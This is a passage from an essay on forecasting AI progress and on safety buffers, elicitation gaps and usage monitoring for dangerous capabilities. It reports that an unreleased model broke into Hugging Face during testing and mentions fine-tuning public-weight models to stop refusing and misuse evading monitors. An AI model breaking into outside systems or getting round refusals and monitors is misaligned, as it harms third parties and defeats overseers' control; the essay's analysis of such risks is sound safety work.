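The contest scored each entry by how often it ranked a randomly chosen pair that gained a link above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Guessing gives 50%. The best methods reached 93%, and more than 99.5% for pairs that went on to appear together in at least three papers. But accuracy can vary a lot between periods. Valente notes that the organisers' example model scored 72% on links formed by 2017 and 88% on those formed by 2020.

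These scores make the methods seem more reliable than they are, because new links are rare. Suppose 1% of 10 million pairs gain a link. A method that scores 93% might flag 80% of those pairs along with 10% of the rest. It would then make 80,000 correct predictions and 990,000 wrong ones, so only about 7% of the flagged pairs would gain a link.

Sui, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics*, report a more useful measure, the share of their top 100 predictions that came true. They trained a model on 1.1 million papers about power engineering and ranked about two million pairs of a method and a problem or object that no paper had yet linked. This table shows how many of the pairs gained a link within 24 months:

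| Pairs | Ranked in December 2015 | Ranked in December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's top 100 | 49% | 72% |
| Top 100 by shared neighbours (Adamic–Adar) | 30% | 23% |
| All unlinked pairs | 1.4% | 1.75% |
| The model's top 100 under a stricter definition of a new pair | 36% | 50% |

The 72% is about 41 times the base rate. The stricter definition excludes pairs that earlier papers had mentioned together under any variant of their names. The 2015 results may be more reliable, because Sui and colleagues had used the December 2019 data while developing another part of their system. Even so, the results are good evidence that people can partly predict which methods researchers will try on which problems.

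About 36,000 of the two million pairs (1.75%) gained a link, but the model's top 100 included only 72 of them. Unexpected pairs also tend to rank lower. Sui and colleagues chose four links between distant parts of the field as examples, and these ranked between 1,551st and 3,996th.

Combinations that involve a new component are also hard to foresee. Nobody could have ranked the pair of BigGAN and CLIP in 2020, because OpenAI had not yet released CLIP. Murdock combined the two 13 days after its release. Sui and colleagues have a separate method that ranks new terms by how much they will grow. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was only 0.29 when the terms first appeared. It rose to 0.66 after a year of data, but by then several of the combinations in the seven cases already existed.

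Link prediction can forecast that researchers will try a pair of techniques but not whether the pair will work, because a paper that reports a failure creates the same link as one that reports a breakthrough. A good link predictor could have listed language models and tree search as a likely pair for reasoning, but its output would not have shown that DeepSeek would fail to make the pair work.

### Predicting which ideas will work

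Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether it is possible to predict which of two AI research ideas will perform better. They collected pairs of methods compared in the same conference paper, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety rules. The predictor reads a description of each method, without results, and predicts which one won on more benchmarks.

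The researchers recruited 25 experts in language processing, five for each of five topics, and had each group vote on pairs from its own topic. They also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers.

| Predictor | Number of pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 45 | 60.0% |
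| Trained system | 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained system, full test | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1 without the extra training, full test | 1,585 | 51.9% |
| Trained system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The experts did no better than chance. With only 45 pairs, this result is imprecise. Experts with a true accuracy of 60% would do that badly about 9% of the time. The actual experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that specialists can easily recognise a winning idea. Wen and colleagues found that people often favoured methods with complicated mathematics even when those methods performed worse.

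Untrained models, including OpenAI's o3, also scored close to 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. The researchers asked each model about each pair twice, reversing the order of the two ideas, and counted an answer as wrong if it changed. Tossing a coin each time would therefore score 25%, so the untrained models were at least fairly consistent, though they chose the wrong idea about as often as the right one.

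The trained system's 77% accuracy is impressive because at least one idea in every test pair was newer than the model's training data. The unpublished ideas are a cleaner test because their results could not have leaked. The system got 21 of those 33 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on most of the pairs and kept 869 for testing. They also required the model to give the same answer whichever item in a pair came first.

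| Model | Main test | Newer ideas from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the winners | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 46.0% |

The ideas in the main test came from the same years as those in the training set, so the model could have learned which kinds of method were winning at the time. A real forecaster does not have that information. The model's advantage over GPT-5 disappeared on ideas from 2024 onwards in fields such as speech synthesis. Both the date and the field had changed, so it is unclear which caused the drop. The version that reasoned first did better on the test set from Wen and colleagues, scoring 67.5%.

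The trained model predicted large differences better than small ones. It chose correctly in 71% of the pairs with close scores and in about 85% of the rest. This is encouraging, because a breakthrough is by definition a large difference. However, GPT-5 did slightly worse on the pairs whose scores were furthest apart.

Neither group of researchers looked at combinations separately. Choosing the better of two ideas is also easier than finding a rare good one among many. Suppose 12 of the 1,225 possible pairs from a list of 50 techniques would produce a large improvement, and a predictor correctly classifies 77% of both the good pairs and the bad ones. It would flag about 9 good pairs and 279 bad ones, so only about 3% of the flagged pairs would work, compared with 1% of all pairs. Testing only the flagged pairs would reduce the number of experiments by about three-quarters, but a laboratory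 still wouldn't know in advance which of those pairs would work.

### How well forecasters have done

Forecasters can skip the question of which techniques will work and predict only how capable AI systems will be. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group assigned to what later happened:

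| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four. They expected far more progress than occurred in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and making cheap hydrogen, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

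Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used such a formula for agents. It has two steps:

Elo = c·date + d, score = σ(e·Elo + f).

The first fits a straight line to the ratings of the best models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The second converts a rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. The letters c to f are constants fitted to past results. In tests on older data, the typical error was about ten percentage points.

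Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, meaning how much effort people put into getting the best performance out of a model. Low elicitation meant using one simple scaffold for every model, while high elicitation included the best published results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

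Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the outcomes, along with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress. Cybench is a set of tasks from hacking competitions.

| Benchmark | Formula, low elicitation | Formula, high elicitation | Survey | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
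| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |

The formula and the people made almost the same errors, forecasting scores that were slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified and far too low on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues had noted that few people had yet tried hard to get good Cybench scores from models, so the published results they extrapolated from probably understated what models could do. The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified was also an underestimate, since even GPT-5 Mini beat it with only a command line.

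The formula has no term for any particular technique, yet it predicted performance on SWE-bench Verified a year ahead to within about six points. If new combinations arrive fairly regularly, the trend already includes their gains, and a forecaster can predict roughly when a level will be reached without knowing how. The Go forecast that came closest to the right date worked the same way.

### Missed combinations or misjudged trends

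Recent forecasting errors seem to come mostly from misjudging the trend. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions by several groups, including his own. In March 2025 he had named reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agent scaffolds among the main drivers of progress. All of them kept working, but his numbers were far too low. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

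Todd gives two reasons. He was unsure whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the S-shaped curve. Even a small rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem, as does a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects only two more points after reaching 10% will soon be forecasting too little progress.

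Epoch AI found a similar mistake in the survey. Some people who explained their low Cybench forecasts had judged the tasks hard instead of extending the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Neither reason involves an unforeseen combination of techniques.

By the time of the 2022 tournament, researchers had published the main ideas behind reasoning models, but nobody had shown how well they worked together. A reasoning model won olympiad gold in 2025. The forecasters probably missed that combination, at least partly. The Forecasting Research Institute's account does not give their reasons, so they may instead have expected the combination but thought it would take longer.

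When forecasters fail to foresee a combination, they can also appear to have misjudged a trend. Reasoning models arrived in September 2024, around the time progress sped up, and may well have caused much of the speedup. Forecasters in 2022 would have had to predict the new method to predict the faster pace, while those in 2025 only had to decide whether that pace would last.

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extending trends fails altogether for tasks that AI cannot yet do. An influential 2013 paper on automation assumed that programmers would have to write rules for every situation a computer might meet, and machine learning soon made that assumption obsolete. Researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not mention programming, mathematics or image generation. Before any system could generate images from arbitrary descriptions, nobody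 could have plotted a trend in that ability.

Erdil would instead estimate how hard a task is from the computation and data that a human brain needs to learn it. This could help predict abilities that have no trend yet, but the estimates are very rough. In 2025 the method gave him about a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, which he thought was too low, though he didn't know by how much. The method also doesn't show which techniques will lead to human-level AI.

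Forecasts can be badly wrong, as they were for mathematics in 2026. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, along with a Lean proof. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, so he misjudged what existing methods could achieve.

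Experts do not always underestimate the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at an earlier survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judges their predictions about right overall.

### Hindsight, and a test that would avoid it

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and this hindsight bias affects every judgement about whether the seven combinations were foreseeable. Tree search with a learned evaluation now seems an obvious way to play Go, but in 2014 many Go programmers doubted that a program could learn a good evaluation.

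Muehlhauser (2016) had the same difficulty when he reviewed decades of AI predictions. He asked himself whether he would have believed the critics of the field's early optimism at the time. He guessed that the most substantial critique would have persuaded him, but he could not be confident.

The historical record can mislead too. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. The quotation became famous, but Minsky denied saying it. Old predictions are therefore useful only if the original text survives, and even then people remember the successful ones best.

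A fair test would fix the candidates and the forecasts before anyone knew the results:

1. Choose 50 techniques by a mechanical rule, such as the most cited new methods of the past two years, and list all 1,225 pairs.
2. For each pair, ask forecasters how likely it is that someone will try it within 24 months, and how likely it is to beat its better part by a stated margin on a named benchmark with equal computation. Ask also for a date and a range for the gain.
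3. Publish the forecasts and the scoring rules, and allow no changes.
4. Have independent teams build the 100 pairs that the forecasters rate highest and 100 chosen at random, whatever anyone else has published.
5. Compare the forecasts with the results, and with simple rivals such as a ranking by shared neighbours.

The fourth step matters most, because it counts failures that nobody would otherwise publish. It would also take a lot of work. Experts spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of the unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used, so 200 pairs would take about ten person-years, although coding agents could now do much of the work. The sample would also have to be large. If one pair in 100 works, a random sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing no successes. If the forecasters could raise the rate to 3%, that chance would fall to 5% for their 100 pairs.

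An easier version would test a language model on results published after its training data end. *CHIMERA* could supply some of the material, since it contains more than 28,000 dated recombinations from AI papers published between 2019 and 2024. But it records what researchers chose to describe in their abstracts, so someone would still have to add pairs that failed or that nobody tried. Human forecasters could not take part, because they cannot forget the results they already know.

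Sui and colleagues have already followed part of this procedure in power engineering. They fixed their decision rules before each evaluation and have frozen a forecast, made from data up to December 2025, to score later. The score will show how well their model predicts what researchers study, but not which ideas work.

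## What this means for anticipating dangerous capabilities

Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computers. The test uses the tools available at the time, but outsiders may later combine the model with better ones. Nobody can reliably predict which combinations will work, so the developer cannot simply include them in the test.

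A technique added later may make a model better at most things. Davidson and colleagues mention an agent that looked someone up online and drafted a personalised phishing email, though it made several critical mistakes. A technique may also add one narrow ability, as when researchers connected a model to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals. Testing the model without these additions would reveal little about either kind of improvement.

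Such additions are often cheap. The computing used to train GPT-4 cost roughly $50 million. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training for a particular purpose, typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a model like GPT-4, those limits are $500,000 and $5,000. Many organisations that cannot afford to train a leading model can therefore afford to improve one. Laws that apply only to very large training runs would miss most of these improvements.

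### Models with public weights

If a model's weights (its parameters) stay on its developer's own computers, the developer can see what users ask for, refuse some requests and close accounts. When someone discovers a dangerous new technique, the developer can add a safeguard for every user at once.

Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, connect it to new tools and keep using it indefinitely. Public weights also make some combinations possible, as when Murdock used CLIP's weights to steer an image generator. A test of a model with public weights therefore has to allow for whatever people invent for as long as they use it, while a test of a hosted model only has to remain valid until the developer can test again and respond.

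OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reflects this difference. Testers try to draw out as much capability as an attacker with the expected level of access could, which includes fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to publish the weights. Publishing the weights of an existing model can also require a new assessment. However, the added danger depends on what is already public. OpenAI's small GLIDE model added little danger because people could already make similar pictures with an older model.

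### The safety buffer

Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, a margin between the capability at which safeguards start and the capability judged dangerous. The compute-equivalent gain gives one way to measure it. Suppose a model would become dangerous at the level it reaches with training compute D, and later techniques will probably bring a gain of g. A model trained with compute C may then come to perform like one trained with g·C, so it needs safeguards once

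C ≥ D / g.

If the danger level D is 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and the multiplier g from later techniques is 5, safeguards should start at 2 × 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would pass today's test, but later techniques would make it perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁷, which is above the danger level.

Testers measure scores, so they need to convert the buffer into points. If the score on the relevant test rises by s points for every tenfold increase in compute, the buffer is

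s·log₁₀ g.

With s = 20 and g = 5, the margin is about 14 points. If a score of 60% would be dangerous, safeguards should start at about 46%.

A developer can also create a buffer by making the test easier to pass. In 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and considered a danger level reached if the model passed at least half the tasks. Counting occasional successes makes sense because later training can make them routine, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

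### How wide to make it

The buffer has to cover the time until the developer can respond, which includes both the wait for the next test and the time needed to install safeguards. If new techniques multiply a model's effective training compute by r each year, a buffer for t years should be about rᵗ. With an invented value of r = 4, it would be:

| Time before the developer can respond | Buffer |
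|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 1 year | 4 |
| 3 years | 64 |

A model with public weights is in the same situation as the last row, or a worse one, because its developer can never respond. The long periods may be overestimates, since gains from separate techniques overlap. The short periods could be far too short if a single new combination causes a jump in capability.

Past gains suggest that a fivefold buffer would sometimes be too small. Davidson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's 2021 verifier for mathematics problems improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26 times would have. Two years later, a better way of training verifiers brought a further gain of about a factor of 8 on a mathematics test. Researchers chose to publish these successes, so a typical technique adds less, but a buffer is meant to cover unusually good techniques too.

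The gain from a technique depends on the task. Toolformer's tools helped greatly with arithmetic and not at all with translation, so the average gain over many benchmarks would be a poor guide to the gain in, say, weapons research. A developer would do better to estimate the gain on tests that resemble the specific danger. It should also test large models where it can, because larger models often benefit more from these techniques.

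Anthropic tried a fixed sixfold buffer in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, which also included a rule that testers should use 1% of compute for elicitation. The company tested again after each fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more computation. A model could therefore use up a factor of four of that buffer between tests, leaving a factor of only 1.5 for mistakes.

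Anthropic removed both numbers in October 2024. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it explains that specific methods can go out of date, and that the science of testing was not mature enough to say precisely how large the buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) also admits on its policy updates page that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, and had relied on rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

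Dropping a number that nobody could justify was reasonable, but outsiders can no longer easily check whether the company has left a large enough margin.

Setting the buffer too wide also has drawbacks. If the effective compute of a developer's models grows tenfold each year, a fivefold buffer brings safeguards forward by about eight months and a hundredfold buffer by two years. During that time, users face restrictions on models that may never become dangerous. In computer security, the restrictions can also hold back defenders, such as the Firefox developers who used Mythos Preview. A very wide buffer would cover every leading model, so it would not help a developer decide which ones need the most attention.

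A rough comparison of costs can help. Suppose safeguards cost K, the harm would cost H, and the safeguards lower the probability of that harm by p. They are worth having if

p·H > K.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the harm H is $200 billion and the safeguards cost $1 billion in computing and lost business, they pay for themselves once p exceeds 0.5%. Nobody can estimate p precisely, but the calculation supports wide buffers for the most severe harms and much narrower ones for lesser harms.

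### How far tests fall short

A buffer that allows only for future techniques is too small if testers miss what people can already get a model to do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test brings out and what a determined user could bring out.

The number of attempts alone can make this gap very large. A version of DeepMind's AlphaCode with 300 million parameters that chose from a million programs per problem beat a version with 9 billion parameters that chose from 1,000. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger version took about 100 times more compute to train. Someone who tested the small version with only 1,000 programs would have underestimated it by the equivalent of more than a 100-fold increase in training compute, despite using the right model and techniques.

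This works only if there is an easy way to recognise a good answer among many bad ones. AlphaCode could test its programs on examples, and someone looking for software flaws can see whether a program crashes. Extra attempts should help less with dangerous capabilities that lack such a check.

Companies sometimes leave even well-known techniques out of their tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic found that in the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had run some tests without letting the model reason step by step or without taking the best of several answers. It thought this was unlikely to have hidden much of the model's ability.

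The part of the gap that comes from scaffolds seems to have shrunk as models improved. SWE-agent's special commands helped GPT-4 Turbo considerably, but METR found in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did not complete significantly longer tasks in their developers' own products than in METR's scaffolds.

That result is only partly reassuring, because METR compared general-purpose scaffolds. A scaffold tuned to a particular kind of task may still add a lot of capability, and an attacker would have good reason to build one.

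Extra computation can also improve a model's performance, though it barely helped Opus 4.5 in METR's tests. The AI Security Institute limited how many tokens each model could use in its simulated attack. A government could use far more, so the institute's result is better read as a minimum.

Testers can also misjudge a model while still testing it. In 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

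### What current rules require

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets detailed rules for elicitation, under which testers use the best available scaffolds, the most capable settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It commits to allowing for this uncertainty, following new techniques and reassessing its tests as needed, but it doesn't specify how much uncertainty it will allow for or when it will reassess them.

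A significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model can also require new tests. OpenAI's examples include letting users fine-tune the model and adding major new features. They don't include a technique invented by outsiders, so OpenAI would retest the model only if it noticed the technique and decided that it mattered.

Some of OpenAI's danger levels already describe combinations of a model with tools. A model can reach Critical, the highest level for cybersecurity, if it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming model Astra. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the level, given "the right tools and access".

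Acting as soon as a danger can't be ruled out works much like a buffer, but doesn't require a number. In this case it gave 25 days' notice. It was also disruptive, since OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. The company announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework, which it thought no longer suited the systems it was building.

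Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model without the stronger safeguards had to be "sufficiently far away" from the danger levels. Anthropic now relies on regular reports. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its tests, its safeguards and the remaining risk for all its public models. The policy contains no numerical buffer, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger level.

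Between regular reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model itself. Neither rule mentions a new technique that makes an already public model more dangerous. Analysis of such a technique would apparently wait for the next regular report, which could be six months away. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does acknowledge that surprises are possible, listing sudden changes in capability with scale among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned models.

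Anthropic has also changed what it promises to do if safeguards are late. It originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay only in certain situations, such as when it clearly leads its competitors in developing a highly capable model. It can still choose to pause at other times. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it did so in November, stopping the general release of new advanced models to allow time for safeguards to improve.

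The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to the buffer that Davidson and colleagues describe. The company sets alert thresholds meant to flag when a model might reach a dangerous capability level before the next round of tests. Testers aim to give the model suitable scaffolds and other additions. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or adjust the thresholds.

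The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with margins most directly. Companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to leave a margin for improvements after the assessment and for tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do. They also agree to match likely attackers' efforts to draw out a model's capabilities, and to keep assessing models after release. Like the companies' own policies, the code leaves the size of the margin to judgement. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on how its practices fit the code and a similar Californian law.

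### Restricting models or watching their use

Critics of buffers can point out that most combinations fail. A developer that assumes a fivefold gain in every dangerous capability will restrict many models that never become dangerous, and people will lose the benefits of those models because of a guess.

This is a good argument against very wide buffers and against banning models that fall inside one. But safeguards can be much milder than a ban. Anthropic uses automatic filters to block requests that could help with chemical or biological weapons, and it can lift the filters for trusted users who need that. It also gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. These measures preserve many of the benefits while the developer learns whether its guess was right.

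Competition is a harder problem. If one company leaves a wide margin and its rivals do not, users may switch to the rivals' models. Anthropic gives a similar reason for no longer promising to meet its strictest safety standards regardless of what others do. It argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a better argument for common rules than for having no margin, but until such rules exist, a company that is more cautious than its rivals bears most of the disadvantage.

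Watching how people use a model may also work better than predicting what they will do with it. Davidson and colleagues accept that good monitoring could reduce the need for both buffers and exhaustive tests. A developer that examines requests and answers can notice a dangerous new technique, even one it didn't foresee, and then limit the features the technique depends on.

OpenAI's new system for such monitoring uses automatic classifiers to check the model's internal activity at every token. It is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying, and it adds about 20% to the computation. OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, and has used it since 7 August whenever Astra works with tools.

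Monitoring cannot prevent misuse of a model whose weights are public, because the developer never sees how people use their copies. It can also fail to catch misuse spread over several services. Jones and colleagues (2024) found that people can misuse a combination of models even when each is safe on its own.

Developers still have to predict a model's capabilities even when they host it and can monitor its use. OpenAI had to decide which models were capable enough to monitor, and it guessed wrong about the one that broke into Hugging Face. Because full monitoring is expensive, developers will be tempted to reserve it for models they already consider dangerous. They would need a buffer for that decision too, so they would have to start monitoring well before they expect a model to be dangerous. An alert after 30 minutes could stop an attack that takes days, but it would come too late if a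 user had already copied dangerous instructions.
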